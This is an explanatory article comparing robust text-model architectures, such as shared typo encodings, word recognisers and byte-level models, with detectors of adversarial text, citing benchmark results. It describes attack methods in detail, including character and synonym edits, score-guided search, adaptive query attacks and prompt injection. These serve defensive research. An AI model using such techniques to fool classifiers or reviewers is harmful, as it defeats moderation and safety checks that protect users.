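# Robust language-model architectures compared with detecting adversarial text

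## Adversarial text and the two ways to defend against it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In text, the alteration, or perturbation, can be as small as one character or as large as an added passage, but the meaning to a human reader stays the same or nearly the same. Spam filters, moderation systems and customer-service software all process text from strangers, some of whom gain if the software misjudges it.

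The two broad groups of defence are robust architectures and detectors. A robust architecture is meant to give the right answer even when the text has been perturbed. Its designers build its input encoding, its layers or its way of computing an answer so that perturbations change the output little. A detector only has to keep anyone from acting on a wrong answer. It labels each input as attacked or clean, so that the operator can block an attacked input, repair it or send it to a person.

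### Three edits to one film review

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) attacked classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. One of the reviews ends with "the result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". Here are three ways to edit it.

| Edit | Altered text |
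|---|---|
| Typo | the result is a powreful, naturally dramatic piece … |
| Synonym swap | the result is an emphatic, naturally dramatic piece … |
| Grammatical slip | the result are a powerful, naturally dramatic piece … |

A person reads all three as praise, but any of them could change a classifier's answer from positive to negative. The typo and the slip are invented for illustration, but "emphatic" is a real substitution that Singh and colleagues' search program made when it attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The program also changed "portray" in the preceding sentence to "describes", producing the phrase "to describes themselves", so word swaps can introduce grammatical slips. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy over the whole test set from 84.2% to 19.5%. It altered about a fifth of the words in each review, enough for an attentive reader to notice something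 odd.

Such edits work because of how a model processes text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. "Powerful" is common enough to be a single token in most vocabularies, but the tokenizer breaks "powreful" into fragments such as "pow", "re" and "ful", whose embeddings have little to do with praise.

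Most current language models, BERT included, are transformers, and their central step is attention. Attention forms a new list of numbers for each token as a weighted average over the tokens of the text:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j, and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive, add up to 1 and depend on how well tokens i and j match. An odd token changes the result for every other token that gives it weight. The model repeats this step in each layer, so the change can spread to the final answer.

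### Kinds of perturbation

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by the size of the unit the attacker edits. Character-level attacks insert, delete, swap or replace letters. Word-level attacks do the same with whole words, most often by substituting synonyms. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase a passage or add a new one, and multi-level attacks combine these methods. In prompt injection, the attacker adds a passage of instructions to material that a language model should only read, to get the model to follow them.

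Tran (2026) provides a finer inventory in *perturber*, a software tool with a catalogue of 68 perturbations. Some are invisible on the page, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter, zero-width spaces between characters and curly quotation marks for straight ones. Others are everyday mistakes, such as "their" for "there" or a doubled space. In all of them, a person takes the text as unchanged, but the sequence of tokens differs. A doubled space lengthens the sequence, while a "their/there" swap can leave its length unchanged, and Tran shows that both can make correct answers to school science questions wrong.

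Plenty of perturbed text has no attacker behind it. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that typing errors and faulty scans of printed pages produce the same kinds of damage as attacks. A model that copes with misspellings therefore serves honest writers as well, while a detector that treats misspellings as a sign of attack will flag many of them.

### Why text is not like an image

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. The gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each input number, gives the direction for every shift. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, because there is no word halfway between "powerful" and "emphatic". The attacker must replace whole words, and the number of possible combinations is large. If each word in a twelve-word sentence can stay as it is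 or be replaced by any of ten acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 11¹² versions, or about three trillion.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested attacks on both images and text. A gradient attack reduced the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier from 98.6% to 0.4%. For text, they trained a spam classifier to 98.75% accuracy, then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, replacing letters with digits, inserting extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. No message changed from spam to legitimate. The results provide little evidence about which model is more robust, because the image attack used its model's gradient, whereas the text edits were not guided by the spam classifier.

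The other difficulty is that an attack must preserve the text's meaning. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but changing one word can reverse a review, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Automatic attacks often fail to preserve meaning. Singh and colleagues print outputs in which one rival program replaced "powerful" with "short" and "tears" with "greed", and another changed the day of a US Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday.

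*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faulty edits inflate attack results. The main target was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice, a probability or a score instead of written text. On film reviews, 93.9% of Jev's correct answers flipped under at least one edit. The researchers had two other language models answer each edited text without seeing the original label, and counted a flip only if both still gave the original answer. This lowered the figure to 73.5%. On a search task that depends on negation, it fell from 98.0% to 20.4%, so most of the apparent failures there were probably caused by faulty edits. Attack results are hard to interpret without such a check.

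### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show which token to change and roughly in what direction. A black-box attacker can only send texts and look at the replies, which help a great deal if they include scores. A typical black-box attack removes each word in turn to measure how far the score drops, then replaces the words that caused the largest drops until the label flips. Singh and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's scores. It starts from a group of altered reviews, favours those that narrow the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative", recombines their edits, adds new edits and repeats.

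How robust a model appears can depend on whether the attacker has access to its internals. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, tested classifiers that detect scam text messages. Generic edits reduced the performance of their two transformer models by less than 3%. Editing the tokens with the highest attention weights, which requires internal access, reduced it by up to 35%.

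Attacks can also be static, meaning fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test, or adaptive, meaning designed or optimised against that defence. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much optimisation adds even when the target has no special defence. A language model proposed 24 edits at a time, the researchers sent each to Jev, and Jev's replies guided the next batch. On 465 pairs of a question and an attack method, the first proposal flipped 13.1% of correct decisions, and the full search flipped 43.2%.

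The gap was even wider for rewordings. A single proposal flipped 0.8% of decisions in the sample, so a tester who stopped there would have called the model nearly immune. On the full set of questions, search flipped 24.1% of decisions with character edits, 9.1% with synonym swaps and 8.0% with paraphrases. Chance does not explain these rates, because Jev gave a wrong answer to only 0.17% of unedited repeat requests. However, the successful character edits took a median of 578 queries each, which a service could notice or limit.

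Static attacks can still do damage, because perturbations carry over from one model to another. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers, tested character edits and synonym swaps made against a small classifier, then gave the same altered texts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The character edits changed the classifier's prediction on 25% of texts and lowered GPT-4o's performance by about 11%. The synonym swaps changed the classifier's prediction on 15.6% of texts and lowered GPT-4o's performance by about 3%.

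### Two goals, stated formally

Let f be a classifier, x a clean text with the correct label y, and B(x) the set of perturbed versions of x that the defender wants to cover, x itself included. B(x) might hold every text that differs from x by at most one character per word, or every text that swaps words for entries in a fixed list of synonyms. A robust classifier satisfies

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

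This condition requires only stability. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything meets it, so a robust classifier must also classify x correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines both requirements in one definition, under which the classifier succeeds on x only if it answers y on every member of B(x).

A classifier with a detector has one more possible output, ⊥, which stands for "rejected". It succeeds on x if

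f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ in B(x).

A detector may refuse an altered text, but it must still classify the clean one, and rejecting clean text counts as an error. Otherwise, a detector that rejected everything would make no errors. Tramèr proved that meeting this standard is nearly as hard as achieving full robustness if computing time is unlimited, although it looks much easier.

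Detection and defence affect users differently. In *Text-Defend*, Omar and Sukthankar describe detection as separating clean inputs from adversarial ones and warning a system's users, and defence as classifying the input correctly without filtering anything out. A robust spam filter puts an altered message in the spam folder without alerting anyone, whereas a detector raises an alarm, and someone has to look at the message or decide in advance how to handle flagged ones.

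Attackers can also overload the reviewers, even when they cannot get a wrong decision executed. Hu and colleagues modelled a service that executes Jev's decisions when the model's confidence is at least 0.8 and passes the rest to a person, which is a simple form of rejection. They used questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold. Under attack, only 58.7% did, so people had to handle the other 41.3%, and 23.5% of the answers that the service still executed were wrong.

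### What counts as architecture

Designers can make a model more robust by changing its input encoding, its layers, or the way it computes an answer. The input encoding converts characters into numbers, and a different encoding can give "powreful" and "powerful" similar or identical representations. The layers, including attention, determine how much one strange token influences the rest. To compute an answer, a system can, for example, classify several altered copies of a text and take a vote.

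In adversarial training, developers add perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data, which changes the model's weights but not its structure. Goyal and colleagues treat it as a separate family of defences, the largest by their count. It combines easily with a robust architecture, so experiments on architectures often include it, and it then takes some care to tell which of the two produced the gain.

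Adversarial training on its own helps unevenly. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five sentiment classifiers by inserting diacritics, the small marks that Arabic uses for vowels, in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*. The weakest classifier, AraBERT, fell to 2% accuracy. Adversarial training raised that to about 22%, but it lowered accuracy on clean text by one or two points and increased training time by 25–40%. It also raised AraBERT's accuracy against paraphrases from 14% to 52%.

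Training also tends to protect a model only against the kind of edit in its training data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training on word swaps made models that rank or score texts steadily more resistant to swaps. The same training gave weak or mixed results against inserted sentences, and sometimes did harm.

### Measures

Five measures recur in the literature.

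| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unperturbed texts that the model classifies correctly |
| Accuracy under attack | Share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack |
| Certified accuracy | Share of texts for which a proof shows that no perturbation in a stated set changes the correct answer |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output it wants |
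| False positive rate | Share of clean texts that a detector wrongly flags |

Many researchers, including Alajmi and colleagues, compute the attack success rate only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the rate is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. For BERT on the film reviews, that gives 1 − 19.5/84.2, or about 77%.

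Accuracy under attack tends to overestimate a model's worst-case accuracy, because the attack may miss prediction-flipping edits that a better search would find. Certified accuracy can underestimate it, since a proof can fail for a text even when no permitted edit would flip the prediction. The true worst-case accuracy over the stated set lies somewhere between the two.

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 90 attacks, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean messages, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

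In general, if a share p of messages are attacks, the detector catches a share t of them and its false positive rate is q, then the share of alarms that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)q).

The same detector would be right in about 95% of its alarms on a test set that is half attacks, simply because the mixture of messages is different. For even half of its alarms to be right at one attack per hundred messages, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

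### Current classifiers and their clean scores

Text classifiers remain vulnerable in 2026. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on a selected set of perturbations, and all 24 models that had not been used to select the perturbations made errors. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test framework by Angelika Romanou and colleagues, applies meaning-preserving edits to standard benchmarks for large language models. The edits lowered performance by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of the variation in scores. Tran reports that, in that work, a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

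Average accuracy can hide the instability. In Tran's own trials, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely affected any model's overall accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

High accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well a model handles adversarial text. The results of Alajmi and colleagues before adversarial training are a good example.

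| Model | Clean accuracy | After added diacritics | After dialect spellings | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 97% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 64% | 22% |
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 91% | 14% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 80% | 11% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 65% | 28% |

AraBERT and XLM-T have the same accuracy on clean text, but XLM-T is 63 points more accurate when diacritics are added. AraBERT does better on dialect spellings, so neither model is more robust to both changes. MARBERT has the highest clean accuracy and strongly resists character edits, but paraphrasing lowers its accuracy to 14%. The paraphrase results should be read with some caution, because the paraphrasing program changed 83% of the text on average and may well have lost the sentiment in places.

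The scam-message study gives a sharper comparison because its models are of different types. Chiuseni and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of scams that a model catches with the share of its flagged messages that are scams. A random forest, an older method here using word statistics, scored 0.941 on clean messages, and the transformer mBERT scored 0.943. Under the heaviest character edits, the random forest fell to 0.044 and mBERT to 0.800, even though the attack on mBERT targeted its most heavily weighted tokens. A second transformer, XLM-RoBERTa, had the best clean score, 0.957, but fell further than mBERT, to 0.734.

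The test set contained only about 71 scam messages, so the difference between the two transformers comes from a few messages. The random forest's performance dropped too much for the small sample to explain. The random forest relies on matching words it has counted before, and a look-alike letter turns a familiar word into an unknown one. A transformer's tokenizer splits the altered word into smaller pieces, some of which are unchanged by the edit.

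## Encodings that give misspelled words the same code

A misspelled word causes errors when the tokenizer breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. Designers can prevent this by replacing the word before the tokenizer runs. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called RobEn that gives a word and its likely typos the same code. The classifier receives only the codes, so if "powreful" and "powerful" share one, the typo cannot change the classifier's answer.

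A fixed function α turns a text x into a sequence of codes, and a model g classifies the sequence. The prediction is

f(x) = g(α(x)).

The function α encodes each word without regard to its neighbours. Developers train g in the ordinary way, but on text that α has encoded. Any type of model can serve as g, and Jones and colleagues used BERT.

### How words come to share a code

Building RobEn starts with choosing which typos to cover. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit to every word in a text: insert a lowercase letter, delete a letter, replace one, or swap two adjacent letters. The attacker must leave the first and last letters in place, because people can usually still read a word whose inner letters are jumbled.

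Different words can produce the same typo. "Aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing, and "abot" could come from "abet" or "about". Since α receives only the typo, it cannot always assign the code of the word the writer meant. Jones and colleagues illustrate the options with five words.

| Grouping | Effect of typos | Distinctions kept |
|---|---|---|
| All five words share one code | No typo changes the code | None |
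| "At" and "aunt" share one code, "about" and "abrupt" another, and "abet" joins either group | Only typos of "abet" can change the code | "At" and "about" remain distinct |
| Each word has its own code | Typos of "aunt", "abet" and "abrupt" can change the code | All |

Merging more words makes the codes more stable, but it also discards distinctions that a task may need. Jones and colleagues put a number on each side of this trade-off. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w, and n(w) the number of different codes that w and its typos can produce. Stability is

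Stab = −Σ ρ(w) n(w),

which is highest when every word leads to a single code. The opposing quantity, fidelity, falls whenever words share a code. For two words with frequencies a and b, their formula gives a loss of 2ab/(a + b). If "at" occurs 1,000 times for each occurrence of "abet", merging them costs about 2 units, whereas merging two words that each occur 1,000 times costs 1,000. Adding a rare word to a common word's group is therefore cheap.

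A weight γ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

Φ = γ Fid + (1 − γ) Stab.

The program starts with 100,000 common words, each in its own group. It repeatedly merges the pair of groups that raises Φ most, and stops when no merger raises Φ further. A typo that several words could produce gets the code of the most frequent of those words. A string that is neither a listed word nor a typo of one gets a code for "unknown".

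At γ = 0 only stability counts, and any chain of words linked by shared typos becomes one group. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but they merge because each shares one with "abet". On film reviews, clean accuracy improved steadily as γ increased, while accuracy under the worst typos rose at first, then fell as more typos changed the codes.

### Checking every possible encoding

The four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 permitted versions. The film reviews in the test set average about 10⁹⁷, too many for any program to try on an ordinary classifier. With RobEn, a program only has to try the different code sequences. Their number is the product of n(w), the number of codes that the versions of word w can produce, over all the words in the text. If three of the four words lead to one code each and the fourth leads to two, all 432 million versions produce two sequences.

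With the balanced grouping (γ = 0.3), 66% of film reviews had exactly one possible sequence, as did 25% of texts in RTE, a test of whether one passage follows from another. Most texts in both sets had fewer than nine. Jones and colleagues ran g on every sequence and counted a text as correct only if all the answers were right. This gives the exact worst-case accuracy over the permitted typos, except that they assumed the attacker would win on the 0.009% of texts with more than 10,000 sequences.

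The RobEn experiments used six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks cover sentiment, paraphrase, entailment and question answering. The attack on systems without RobEn was a search that alters one word at a time and keeps the five most damaging versions at each step. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under search attack | Exact worst-case accuracy |
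|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Not computable |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | Not computable |
| Spelling correction, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | Not computable |
| RobEn with γ = 0, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn with γ = 0.3, then BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The second system is a weak form of adversarial training, since nobody chose its typos to fool the model. Balanced RobEn's worst-case accuracy is 36 points higher than the spelling corrector's measured accuracy. The corrector was tested with only a limited search for typos that fool it, so the true gap is probably larger.

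RobEn lowers clean accuracy by an average of ten points. On these averages, it gives more correct answers than plain BERT only if attacks make up more than about 13% of incoming texts, although a service may care more about the errors that an attacker chose. The loss ranges from 4 points on paraphrases of news sentences to 15 on MNLI, a large entailment test.

Jones and colleagues stress that RobEn's encoding has to be built only once. They used the same word groups for all six tasks, and the groups would also work with a newer model in place of BERT. Developers still have to train each model on the codes, and groups built without regard to the task cannot be tailored to preserve the distinctions that a particular task needs.

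The accuracy lost by merging words under one code depends on how many words share possible typos. Jones and colleagues also tested an attack that rearranges a word's inner letters in any order. For this attack, α can sort the inner letters, so every scrambled version gets the same code. The attack reduced BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%, while RobEn's was 81.4% with or without it.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, investigated why this encoding loses so little information. In a large collection of British English, only 0.12% of distinct words, such as "form" and "from", shared a code with another word. They also trained small versions of BERT from scratch. The version trained on sorted text averaged 0.675 on GLUE, against 0.712 for ordinary text, and reached 0.709 with four times as much training. It remained weaker at judging whether sentences are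 grammatical. When they sorted the first and last letters too, extra training did not help, which suggests that this encoding had permanently removed information.

### Restoring the word instead

The spelling corrector in the comparison came from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). It tries to recover the intended word, whereas RobEn merges the candidates. The design, called a semi-character network, represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter between them, so it ignores the order of the inner letters, as sorting does. A recurrent network then processes these representations in sequence, in both directions, and predicts the correct word at each position.

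The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it needs a back-off rule for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried three: leave the unknown word as it is, replace it with the neutral word "a", or pass it to a second recogniser trained on more text. They attacked a BERT sentiment classifier by trying every permitted edit to one inner letter, then adding a second edit.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
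|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words replaced by "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second recogniser gave the lowest word error rate, 6.9% against 10.6% for the neutral word, but the neutral word protected the classifier better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They perturb one word of a sentence in all n permitted ways, count the distinct inputs that reach the classifier, and divide by n. The average over sentences was 30.3% when unknown words passed through, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. An attacker who can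 force fewer distinct inputs has fewer chances to find one the classifier gets wrong. However, the neutral word also replaces correctly spelled names, and on a paraphrase task it lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84%.

RobEn takes the same reasoning further by turning most typos of a word into the same input. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect corrector would be better, because it would undo the typos and keep every distinction between words. But existing correctors make mistakes, and an attacker can search for typos that cause them. The recogniser also uses neighbouring words, so an edit to one word can change the correction of another, and there are too many possible outputs to check. On film reviews, the recogniser achieved 75.0% accuracy against a single typo, while RobEn's exact accuracy was 80.7% with a typo allowed in every word.

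A third kind of front end rewrites the whole text. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 language model called ATINTER to turn attacked sentences back into the originals and leave clean ones alone. The training examples came from TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, and included the partly altered sentences the attack produces along the way. On short film reviews, the share of texts that withstood TextFooler rose from 4.8% to 24.0%, while accuracy on clean text fell by only 0.4 points. On news articles, the share rose from 18.2% to 73.0%.

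The same rewriter, trained on film reviews with BERT, protected RoBERTa, a related classifier, about as well without retraining. It helped much less on entailment, where the share rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%. ATINTER lowers clean accuracy far less than RobEn does, but it offers no guarantee, and most attacks on short reviews still succeeded. Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool the rewriter itself.

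### Edits outside the assumed set

RobEn's guarantee covers only the typos that its designers chose. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens outside that set, using an attack called Charmer. It finds the most influential positions in a sentence, tries every available character there, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats. They used it on film reviews to attack BERT protected by each defence, first with five restrictions modelled on the earlier studies, then with one restriction lifted at a time.

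| Edits allowed | Attack success against the word recogniser | Attack success against RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| Only those within all five rules | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Also words shorter than four letters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Also repeated edits to one word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Also the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Also the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Also characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
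| Any edit | 100% | 100% |

RobEn withstood an adaptive attack that broke the recogniser most of the time when the misspellings came from the assumed set, but both failed on misspellings outside it. A likely reason for RobEn's failure is that putting a digit or symbol inside a word produces a string RobEn has never listed, which gets the "unknown" code. An attacker can in effect delete any word from the classifier's input by writing it in a form such as "m0vie", which a person can still read.

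Changing the first letter is more debatable because it can turn one word into another, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a sentence can keep its meaning even if one of its words does not. Designers could extend the encoding to cover such edits, but each addition would link more words and so further reduce accuracy on clean text.

Typo codes don't cover synonyms or grammatical errors. "Powerful" and "emphatic" are both correctly spelled, as are "is" and "are", so RobEn isn't designed to give either pair the same code. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, had already applied shared codes to synonyms, grouping words whose embeddings lie close together. On long film reviews, this lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 92.3% to 89.5% but raised its accuracy under the PWWS synonym attack from 40.7% to 89.3%. However,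 the researchers drew the synonyms for every method from the same embeddings, so the attack's substitutions probably stayed largely within the defense's groups. Jones and colleagues expect inserted sentences and rearranged syntax to be harder to cover with any kind of code.

### Spelling repair for current models

The experiments on RobEn and the word recogniser date from when BERT was a leading model, but typos still lower the accuracy of larger models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put random typos in 10% of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. Mistyped keys lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also reports that both small and large models lose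 accuracy, by amounts that vary considerably between languages.

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of repairing text before passing it to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with unreliable results. A spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to mistyped keys on reading questions, but it made results worse when the typos were swapped letters, because it often chose the wrong dictionary word. When the model corrected its own input, accuracy on the reading questions fell from 73% to 13% because it changed facts in the passage. Using a much larger model to rewrite the input recovered all the lost accuracy in one of four conditions but didn't help in the other three.

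Putting back the exact original tokens restored accuracy completely, so the damage was to the input, not to the model's ability to reason. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers should build robustness into the representation, for instance with models that read characters or bytes.

Where such an encoding must handle errors depends on the language. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that typos inside a block hurt Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did.

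No encoding can recover altered numbers. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, swapping letters or digits made 77% of correct answers wrong when the swap affected a numeral, and 33% when it did not. Swapping 48 to 84 leaves a valid number, and a human reader could not recover the original either, so some of the measured loss comes from changed questions. If 48 and 84 had the same code, the swap would not change the model's input, but the model could no longer do the sum because it could not tell the two numbers apart.

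## Models that read bytes or pixels instead of word pieces

RobEn and spelling correctors handle typos before the tokenizer runs. Designers can also remove the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary. Some models process a text's bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store characters, and others process an image of the text.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

Most current language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large collection of text, so common words become single tokens. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text.

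A tokenizer's merges might build "powerful" by forming "er", joining it to "pow" to make "power", and then adding "ful". In the misspelling "powreful", the "r" comes before the "e", so the merges never form "er" or "power", and the word is left in the fragments "pow", "re" and "ful".

A misplaced space can do the same. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). If the space is one letter too far to the right, as in "güns ayısı", the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which is either of the original words.

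*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measures how much a text edit disturbs the tokens using token-edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one token sequence into another. Across five tokenizers, changing a single character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

The difference is larger at equal rates of damage. Replacing 10% of a text's characters disturbed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as dropping 10% of its words, and the ratio fell towards 4 at higher rates. Part of this gap comes from how the rates are defined. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error, whereas dropping 10% of words affects only that 10%.

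### Which tokenizers suffer most from typos

Ordinary models differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights but different tokenizers. They tested the models on easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each question.

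The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each model lost, for eight of the tokenizers. The "noise" columns combine typos, scanning errors, look-alike letters and spacing mistakes. The names refer to tokenizers, and all the models are the small ones trained for this experiment.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Average over all changes |
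|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 5% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 25% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 14% | 16% | 25% | 26% |
| Aya | 14% | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 21% | 27% |

Tekken lost the most accuracy from English spelling and grammar errors, and Aya lost the most from English noise. ByT5, which splits text into bytes, lost the least from spelling and grammar errors, but other tokenizers did better on English noise. TokenMonster has the best average, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, all from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it does well because it limits the number of ways to tokenize the same word. For example, it has one token for "hello" with or without a space in front, where many tokenizers have two. However,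 the model using TokenMonster was less accurate on unaltered questions.

A larger model helped only a little. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

Simple clean-up before tokenizing was very effective against one kind of change, decorative Unicode characters such as circled letters. The models lost 53% of their accuracy on average when given these characters, but the model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%. That tokenizer first converts decorative characters to plain ones, so the variants get the same code, much as typos do in RobEn. The drawback is that the model cannot write decorative characters.

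### Patches that follow predictability

A wrong letter in an English text changes only one byte. But processing bytes takes more computation. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so a model that runs all its layers on every byte has to process a sequence more than four times as long.

The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, reduces the cost by grouping bytes into patches. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, first train a small language model to predict each byte from those before it. They then compute the entropy of its prediction at position i,

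Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the next byte is v. Entropy is high when many bytes are about equally likely, and in the basic version a new patch starts wherever it exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", both the "G" and the "e" after it are hard to predict, but the rest of the name follows easily. The "G" therefore becomes a patch of its own, and everything from the "e" onwards becomes another.

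A light encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one list of numbers. The large transformer, which does most of the computing, runs once per patch, and a light decoder turns its output back into bytes. Patches don't have to come from a fixed list, so the model can encode any misspelled word.

The encoder looks up an embedding for each byte and for every run of three to eight bytes, so one wrong letter affects the lookups at up to eight positions.

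Pagnoni and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same amount of computing. One was a BLT, and the other used Llama 3's architecture and tokenizer. They tested both on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage, so guessing gives 25%. The last column shows Llama 3.1, which had 16 times as much training data.

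| Change to the text | Llama 3 design, 1 trillion tokens | BLT, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Spaces between letters | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Missing characters | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Repeated characters | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

BLT was more accurate under every change than a token-based model given equal training. Over the five changes, BLT averages 65.1%, although Pagnoni and colleagues print 64.3%, and the token-based model averages 56.9%. Llama 3.1 averages 64.3%, so a token-based model can make up most of the difference with enough data.

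More data did not help in the same way with tasks about individual letters. On exercises such as spelling a word or replacing one of its letters, BLT scored 54.1%, the Llama 3 model 27.5% and Llama 3.1 20.0%.

### Boundaries that the model learns

BLT's patches depend on a separate model that training does not adjust to suit the main one. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced, learns where to cut as part of its own training. An encoder produces a list of numbers for each byte. From these, the model computes a vector qₜ for byte t and a vector kₜ₋₁ for the byte before it, and then a boundary score:

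pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts where pₜ is at least 0.5, which happens when neighbouring bytes have dissimilar representations. The main network then processes one vector per chunk.

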